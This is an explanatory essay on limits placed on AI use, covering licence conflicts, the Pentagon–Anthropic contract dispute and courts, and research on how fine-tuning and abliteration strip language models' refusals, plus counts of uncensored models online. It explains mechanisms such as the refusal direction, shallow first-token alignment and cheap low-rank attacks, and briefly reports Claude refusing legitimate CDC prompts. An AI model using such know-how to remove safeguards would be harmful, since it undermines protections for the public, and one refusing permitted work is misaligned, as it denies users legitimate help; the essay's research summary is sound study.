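Other users may break a licence without knowing that it applies to them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licence terms across 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, its developers dropped the model's restrictive terms and released the application under a permissive licence. Someone who downloads such an application sees terms that allow almost anything, although the original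 restrictions may still be legally binding.

The 35.5% covers restrictive terms in general, so it doesn't show how often bans on military use are dropped. Many of the developers were probably careless rather than malicious. Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype that checks almost 200 kinds of clause and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Better software could therefore fix many of these conflicts, but it would have made no difference to ChatBIT.

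### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract limits should have been easier to uphold than Meta's licence, because Anthropic knew who its customer was, had a signed agreement and was selling to its own government. The best account of what happened is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws largely on undisputed facts.

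American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. The terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin described these restrictions as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

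In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

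The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon also had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called in real time. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

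Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off Claude within days. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

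### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries.

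The Pentagon had said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model stays the same once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it, and that Anthropic can't access, change or shut it down. The government then relied mainly on its loss of trust in Anthropic, including the fear that the company might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

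The federal appeals court in Washington, however, sided with the government on the other law. It refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported its final ruling for the government, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

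At the May hearing, two of the judges had dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it applies to every large language model. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends on whether officials could trust the company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress's own words point to different threats.

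On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

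The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, after its chief information officer ordered in March that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the department had finished later than planned because so many systems contained Claude. One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. Palantir's chief technology officer said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells that platform to the Pentagon, so it had a reason to play down any disruption.

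### What makes a limit hold

| Limit | What stands behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PALs | Secret codes and a lock deep inside the weapon | No publicly known bypass |
| Altered HIMARS launchers | Modified equipment, and control over the missiles | No known bypass before US policy changed |
| Condition on long-range ATACMS | Future deliveries, and strikes that everyone can see | Apparently held until Biden lifted it |
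| DJI's no-fly zones | Software on a drone that the owner controls | Altered firmware removed them, and DJI later turned them into warnings |
| Llama's ban on military use | The threat of legal action | Chinese military researchers ignored it |
| Anthropic's two contract limits | A contract, and the Pentagon's wish to keep using Claude | No known breach, but the Pentagon changed supplier |

Users have a reason to respect a limit on paper if they expect to lose more than they would gain by breaking it. Let G be the gain from the forbidden use, p the chance that the supplier finds out, and L the loss that would follow. A user who cares only about these consequences will comply when

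p × L > G.

Ukraine would almost certainly have been caught if it had broken the terms, and it would then have lost missiles it badly needed. The Chinese researchers were also likely to be caught, because they published their work, but Meta could do almost nothing to them. Detecting a violation is therefore not enough to restrain use if the supplier cannot penalise it.

The Pentagon's position was different because Anthropic had little chance of detecting a breach of contract. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. A leak might still have revealed a breach, and some officials presumably keep to a contract because they signed it. The absence of any known breach is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon complied.

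A supplier can also stop users who have nothing to lose if it keeps back something they can't make or copy. The United States kept the codes to its bombs and, for a time, the missiles for Ukraine's launchers. By contrast, DJI's customers had the whole drone, and Anthropic had delivered a complete, working model. A developer that hosts its model keeps back the weights, so it can enforce orders such as the US government's June 2026 export directive on Claude Fable 5.

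Trained refusals can block a request when it is made, which the contract's ban on autonomous warfare could not do. But they can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. The contract could specify which customer it applied to, but a model often can't tell a government scientist from someone pretending to be one.

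A continuing supply relationship gives power to whichever side can more easily do without the other. Ukraine had no substitute for ATACMS, whereas the Pentagon had several for Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but it kept its limits because it was willing to lose the customer. Those limits applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could still seek the same uses from another company.

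### Should a seller limit what a state may lawfully do?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He accepts that it may criticise the government or decline its business. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no such power over a software company. Another, more practical worry is that a military that buys from ten AI companies could end up with ten different lists of forbidden uses.

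Anthropic's supporters reply that a government that dislikes the company's terms can buy from someone else but may not punish the company for offering them. The *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers Claude's safeguards as well as what Anthropic says about them. This argument is more convincing on whether the government may punish Anthropic than on who should decide how a military uses AI.

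Governments also restrict lawful uses of the weapons they supply to other states. International law allows a country under attack to strike military targets on the attacker's territory, yet the United States forbade Ukraine to do so with ATACMS missiles. The restriction bound Ukrainians, who don't vote in American elections, and this weakens a reply Thayer could make, that the US government answers to voters and Anthropic doesn't. If that restriction was acceptable, a use being lawful isn't enough to rule out a seller's limit on it.

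The objection is strongest when a seller can interfere after delivery or when the buyer has no other supplier. Neither was true of Anthropic. It couldn't switch off the models it had delivered, and the Pentagon replaced the company in about seven months. The objection would be stronger if one company were far ahead of its rivals and ran its model only on its own servers.

A seller's limit also gives the public little lasting protection, because the next supplier may not insist on it. Congress could set a limit that binds the Pentagon whichever company it buys from. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would do this for the review of autonomous weapons. A statute would also meet Thayer's demand that elected officials decide, although the Pentagon would still have to let someone check whether it complied.

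## Why does fine-tuning remove a language model's guardrails?

Unlike a contract, refusal training changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model carries the refusals. But anyone who can fine-tune the weights can train the refusals away, often with very little effort, because of how developers added them.

### What each stage of training changes

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. General training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. A model has to learn a good deal of chemistry to predict a chemistry textbook well. This training produces a *base model*, which has most of the knowledge the finished product will have but only continues whatever text it receives.

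The developer then trains the base model on a much smaller set of conversations, so that it answers questions and declines harmful requests. This stage adjusts the same weights, but it doesn't train the model to forget what it learned about subjects such as chemistry. It only has to make a refusal more probable than an answer when a request looks harmful, and recognising such a request takes some knowledge of the subject. Deeb and Roger found that even methods designed to delete facts left most of them in the weights. Refusal training doesn't try to delete facts, so later fine-tuning only has to undo the smaller change made in this second stage.

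### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's guardrails. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

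| Fine-tuning material | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| A common set of harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| A second harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, while the original safety training had used thousands or even millions of examples. The harmless datasets damaged the guardrails less, but a customer who used them had no reason to expect any damage. The grades measure only whether a model complied, so they don't show whether its instructions would have worked.

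None of the training examples appeared among the 330 test requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo can't have learned how to answer hundreds of unrelated questions from ten examples, so it must already have been able to answer them, and fine-tuning must have disabled something common to all the refusals. Researchers have since looked for that common element in the wording of the answers, in the model's internal activity and in the weights.

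### Refusal training mostly changes the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base version of Llama 2, which had no refusal training, and began its answers for it with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate for Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, from 85.4% to 1.0%.

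A base model whose response opens with "I cannot" tends to continue refusing, because people who write those words seldom go on to do the thing, and the model learns this pattern in general training. Refusal training can therefore succeed by making a refusal the likely opening, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

To check whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model with its base version, token by token, along the same harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

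D = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) ),

where p(w) is the probability that the chat model gives to token w, q(w) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the two models agree completely, D is zero. Suppose only two openings are possible, "I" for a refusal and "Sure" for an answer. If the chat model gives them 95% and 5% and the base model gives them 5% and 95%, D is about 2.65.

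For both Llama and Gemma, the chat and base models diverged far more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama produced harmful content in 42% of cases.

A model can look safe even if refusal training has only made it unlikely to begin a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose refusal training lowers the probability of the opening to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest at 90%. The model then gives a harmful answer in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the opening to 95% and leaves the rest at 90%, the model gives a harmful answer in about 86% of attempts.

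Ordinary refusal training does little to change what a model writes after the first few words of an answer, because it rarely covers answers that start out harmful. Example answers written by people don't start giving bomb instructions and then switch to a refusal. When training instead grades the model's own answers, almost all of them soon begin with a refusal, which leaves few harmful continuations to penalise.

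This also explains why the guardrails fail so quickly. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights most where the model's predictions are furthest off. The error for a token is usually measured as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.1% has an error of 6.9, while one with a probability of 90% has an error of 0.1. In a harmful example, the improbable tokens come mainly at the start, so fine-tuning changes the opening of the model's answers first. As Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

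"A few tokens deep" describes what the model writes, and may not describe its internal activity. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, there are clearer signs that the model has recognised the content as harmful. How deep the guardrails go also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard method, with the suppression extending well into the answer.

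### The refusal direction

While a model processes a request, it represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer of weights updates that list in turn. These numbers are the model's *activity* and, unlike the weights, they differ from one request to the next. A model with 14 billion weights may use 5,120 numbers for each token, which we can treat as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions.

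In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights, and in each they found one direction in this space that largely controlled whether the model refused.

In a simplified example with two dimensions, suppose the activity averages (1, 1) for harmless requests and (4, 5) for harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the refusal direction, r = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way.

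Now take a harmful request whose activity is x = (5, 5). To find how far it points along r, multiply the matching numbers and add them: 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so this request lies well on the refusing side. Subtracting that part of the activity gives

x − 7r = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new point scores zero along r, so the signal in that direction that later layers use to produce a refusal is gone. The part of the activity at right angles to r is unchanged and can still represent what the request was about. Adding 5r to the harmless average has the opposite effect, moving it to (4, 5), where harmful requests usually lie.

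Removing the direction from real models made them answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the activity changes the behaviour. The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, without further training. The models' scores on tests of ability barely changed, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. One direction out of 5,120 is 0.02% of the space, which helps explain why so little else changed.

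### Is there really only one direction?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They searched for other directions that control it and found cones of them, with up to five dimensions, in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Some of the directions worked independently, meaning that removing one hardly changed how strongly another appeared in the model's activity. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of these independent directions at once prevented more refusals than removing the original single direction.

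Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, harmful or not. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

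Removing the safety direction was more selective than strengthening it. When Joad and colleagues removed it, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model whose refusals have been suppressed may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

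Refusal thus involves more than a single direction, but that doesn't make it much harder to remove. Five dimensions out of several thousand are still very few, and the first direction alone was enough to defeat most safety refusals. This evidence all comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can't inspect the activity of a hosted model.

### Why a small change to the weights is enough

Fine-tuning changes weights, not activity, so we still need to know how large a change it has to make. A layer stores many of its weights in square grids called matrices. If the activity is a list of 5,120 numbers, each of these matrices has 5,120 × 5,120 weights, or about 26.2 million.

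A *low-rank update* changes the whole grid using far fewer numbers than the grid contains. The simplest kind, rank one, consists of a column, a, and a row, b, of 5,120 numbers each. Multiplying each number in the column by each number in the row gives a change for each of the 26.2 million weights.

| Update to one grid | Numbers to learn | Share of the full grid |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight separately | 26,214,400 | 100% |
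| Rank 8 | 81,920 | 0.31% |
| Rank 1 | 10,240 | 0.04% |

Such an update can make only certain changes, but it suits a behaviour that depends on one direction. When activity x passes through the grid, a rank-one update adds a × (b · x) to the result, where b · x measures how far x points along b. If x is at right angles to b, the update adds nothing. In the two-dimensional example, let b be the refusal direction r and let a be −r. The update then subtracts 7r from the harmful request at (5, 5), just as before, and has no effect on activity at (0.8, −0.6).

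Other measurements suggest that refusal depends on a small part of the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how sensitive a model's answers are to changes in its weights. The most sensitive direction in each part of the model accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety behaviour, while deleting a similar share elsewhere leaves its abilities intact.

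Low-rank updates are a standard way to fine-tune models for ordinary purposes with little compute, so attackers don't have to invent a method of their own. They aren't unusually dangerous in themselves. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with small amounts of harmless data, they weakened refusal less than ordinary fine-tuning did, probably because they limited how much the weights could change. This protection weakened as the amount of data grew.

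### How harmless training does the same damage

In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on harmless datasets raised the rate of harmful answers by 11 to 26 percentage points. This is surprising if refusal depends on so few directions, because a random change to the weights would almost entirely miss them. In a space with n dimensions, a step in a random direction puts on average only d/n of its squared length into any given set of d dimensions. For a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 7 million.

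One explanation is that fine-tuning changes how a model begins its responses. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in a specialised dataset often go straight to the answer. The model therefore predicts the first few tokens badly, and fine-tuning makes large changes there. Qi and colleagues suggest that these changes also affect the openings of refusals.

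Their figures fit this idea. When they fine-tuned Llama to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 25.5% over more than 600 updates, and 86% of that rise came in the first ten. When they made the first ten updates gentler, the rate ended at only 3.8%. Gentler updates did not protect against deliberately harmful examples, which still raised the rate to 89%. Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always remove the guardrails. Training on mathematics problems raised Llama's rate only to 3.3%, and Gemma's stayed below 3% on all three harmless tasks.

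Springer and colleagues explain mathematically how training can curve towards the sensitive directions even if the first updates avoid them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the drift into those directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by at least 16. The result applies only early in training, and the main version of the proof assumes that the model starts with perfect safety behaviour.

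The two explanations differ on whether the first few updates weaken refusal directly. The summarising experiment suggests that they do, because gentler early updates prevented most of the damage. But the training path could also bend towards weakening refusal within ten large steps, which would fit the other explanation. Both could be correct for different tasks.

Guo and colleagues found evidence against another theory, that the damage comes from a few unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety training. They fine-tuned on the examples with the most conflict, on those with the least, and on a random selection, and all three did comparable damage. This suggests that a company couldn't protect its model just by screening out the high-conflict examples. In the worst case, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised a model's rate of harmful answers from almost zero to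 85.7%, while its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

They also found that a damaged model's internal signal for refusing still grew as a harmful request passed through the layers, but its signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. When they copied activity between the damaged and undamaged versions, the last layer had the most influence on which signal dominated. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what the model needed to recognise harm.

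### What follows for anyone relying on refusals

If refusal is a small addition that leaves the knowledge in place, the cost of removing it should depend little on the cost of building the model. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusals from a model with 70 billion weights costs less than $5. A developer could increase its spending on general training tenfold and produce a far more capable model whose refusals were no harder to remove.

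Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals should leave most of its abilities intact, and Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found this in all 21 open-weight models they tested in *TAMPERBENCH*. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on a few examples can unlock only what the model already knows.

Finally, people sometimes remove guardrails by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model to summarise customer calls will probably test the summaries, but even if they are excellent, the model may have stopped refusing harmful requests. The company won't find out unless it tests for that separately after every round of fine-tuning.

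## How reliably, and how often, are open models stripped of their guardrails?

A company that fine-tunes a model may remove its guardrails by accident, but many people remove them on purpose and publish the altered models for anyone to download. Researchers have measured how reliably guardrails can be removed by attacking models, and how often people do it by searching public websites for altered copies.

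### Attacks on 21 open-weight models

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest test of reliability, TamperBench. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to about 8 billion weights. Six kinds fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless material to imitate a well-meaning company, and one alters its internal activity while it runs.

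Fine-tuning can fail if the attacker chooses the wrong settings. The researchers therefore ran 40 trials of each attack on each model and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, considering only trials in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that had scored 50%, for instance, could drop to 45%. This rule excluded the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, whose score fell from 59% to 18%.

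An automatic grader scored each response to a harmful request from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for the most specific and convincing answers. Each of the 21 models averaged more than 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, so none refused more than about a quarter of the requests under that attack. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, so the score measures willingness to help better than it measures danger.

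Some guardrails were weak to begin with. The chat version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after.

Larger models were no better at resisting attack. In a smaller experiment with 30 trials each, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight versions. A second attack reached 0.88 on Qwen3-32B, almost the same as on the smaller Qwen3 model.

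Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the guardrails, though much less. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.35 afterward, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage a typical company would see, because the researchers again picked the most damaging settings, while a company would pick the ones that worked best for its own task.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. In the best case, a defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help against accidents or half-hearted attempts, but a determined attacker can train for longer.

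TamperBench covers only defences that make a model refuse, not attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. It also provides little information about the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

### One attempt or many

A worst-case score measures what an attacker can achieve after many tries. A single attempt is less reliable, especially with abliteration, which edits refusals out of the weights without further training. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, applied several versions of the technique to ten models and gave each edited model 972 harmful requests. One version left Google's Gemma 4 refusing 90% of them, no fewer than before, while another cut its refusals to 0.6%.

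Young compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of models to see whether the newer ones better resist having their guardrails removed. The result depended on the pair and the method. With one group of methods, the newer OLMo model still refused 37 percentage points more often than its predecessor. With a different method, the newer Gemma refused 26 points less often than the older one. Chance may explain some of these differences, because repeating the edits on the two smallest models typically moved the refusal rate by 9 points, and once by 25.

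This unreliability protects the public less than it might seem to, because people who fail can try again and only the successes need to circulate. Young also tested eight stripped models that other people had published. Four refused less often than Young's best version of the same model, including one that refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14% for Young's. Someone who wants a stripped model can download a published one instead of attempting the edit.

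### Counting the altered models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched names, tags and descriptions on the model-sharing website Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". Sokhansanj excluded other kinds of AI, such as image generators, and by 9 September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts.

A keyword search misses stripped models whose makers don't advertise the fact. It can also catch models with their guardrails intact, particularly since "roleplay" was one of the search terms.

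10a Labs, an AI security company, later tried to filter out these false matches by running 17,727 search results through an AI classifier, which rejected 30% of them. The company's *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

| What 10a Labs found on Hugging Face | Repositories |
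|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Stripped models merged with others | 547 |
| Datasets for malicious training | 178 |

The number of distinct stripped models is therefore much smaller than the headline figure. The copies still matter, because compressed copies can run on ordinary computers, and each copy is one more place to find the model if the original disappears.

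The two totals can't be compared to measure growth because their methods differ, but the dates in 10a Labs' data show that publication sped up. People published about 89 original stripped models a month until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. More than two-fifths of all the originals date from that period.

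*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, so stripped models and their copies made up fewer than one in 200.

### Why downloads are not users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the altered models, with no figures for about a tenth of the models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular ordinary model, had 38.4 million alone. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models up to March 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but downloads of altered models seem to equal only one or two per cent of that total.

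Nobody can tell how many people the 43.1 million downloads represent. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and one person may download the same model many times, for instance whenever they rent a new cloud server. But a single download can supply a chatbot that thousands of people use, and the count leaves out copies shared through other websites.

Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty supplied 85.8%. 10a Labs found a similar pattern among those who repackage models, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face could therefore reach much of the supply by acting against a few accounts, but this might not achieve much. One of the three accounts, with 11% of the copies, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its data, but other people's copies of the same models remained in circulation.

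Some evidence of use comes from GitHub, where programmers share software. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications there that ran on stripped models, recommended them or used them by default. Its classifier labelled 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. The 25% is a poor guide to how people use stripped models in private, because a public project with a sinister name may have no users and a competent criminal has little reason to publish anything.

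### What stripped models agree to do

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests about subjects such as fraud, disinformation and violence. The unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the altered ones, which their makers advertised as uncensored, with 80.0%. (A preliminary version of the study put the figure for altered models at 74.1%.) Partial answers counted as compliance. The 20 altered models were not chosen at random but were mostly large, recent examples from different families, so the 80% may not apply to the typical altered model.

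The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism piloted in July 2026, produced higher figures on a narrower subject. It graded nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to requests for help with terrorism. Two were stripped versions that outsiders had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These percentages are fairly rough, since the benchmark graded an average of only about 90 answers per model, and two models are too few to represent the thousands of stripped models.

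Many of the other models would help an attacker even with their guardrails in place, though removing the guardrails makes them comply more often and more reliably. Only 57% of all answers were full refusals, and 15% gave a warning followed by the material anyway. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating an intent to cause harm, although the technical content of the request was the same. The testers asked each question once and did not argue with refusals, so a persistent user would probably have got more.

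### The gap grows with size

Removing refusals from a model that knows little does little harm. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined willingness and knowledge in one measure:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on a knowledge test.

The *safety gap* is the difference in this measure between the released model and the same model without its guardrails. The knowledge test consists of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The dangerous requests are a separate set.

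For Meta's Llama 3 models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the version with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, and stripping the guardrails hardly changed it. Most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, which kept their effective capability below 0.05, but the version with 70 billion weights complied much more often. Stripped models answered up to 95%. At that rate, the smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81, so the gap between the released and stripped versions would be much wider for the large model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

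Each question in the measure has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right by guessing. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, the smallest model's score falls to 40% and the largest model's to 80%. The gap then grows even faster with size than it does in the published measure. A bigger uncertainty is whether a model that passes a multiple-choice test can guide someone through laboratory work.

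A developer who tests only the released model would miss this trend, because the refusals hide it. 10a Labs found that 41% of altered models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a gaming PC or a laptop. Given the trend, the typical stripped model is one of the less dangerous ones, and a few very large models could matter more than all the rest.

### Side effects on ability and judgement

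Stripping a model's guardrails usually changes its scores on tests of ability only slightly, so loss of ability may do little to deter people. The average scores of Young's 42 edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning did more damage, lowering the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with the smallest losses in the largest models. Editing out the refusal direction had almost no effect on quality.

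Changes in judgement are harder to notice. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked two models and their stripped versions to predict whether 60 shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall each week, for 18 weeks. The models never refused this task, so any difference had to be a side effect of the stripping. Across 21,600 predictions, the stripped Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words that express doubt. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen.

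None of the four models could predict share prices, so the extra optimism had no basis. However, the same person had stripped both models, and another method might have different effects. A company that adopts a stripped model because it refuses less might also get a more optimistic view of its sales forecasts, a problem that wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a phishing email.

### Is the information online anyway?

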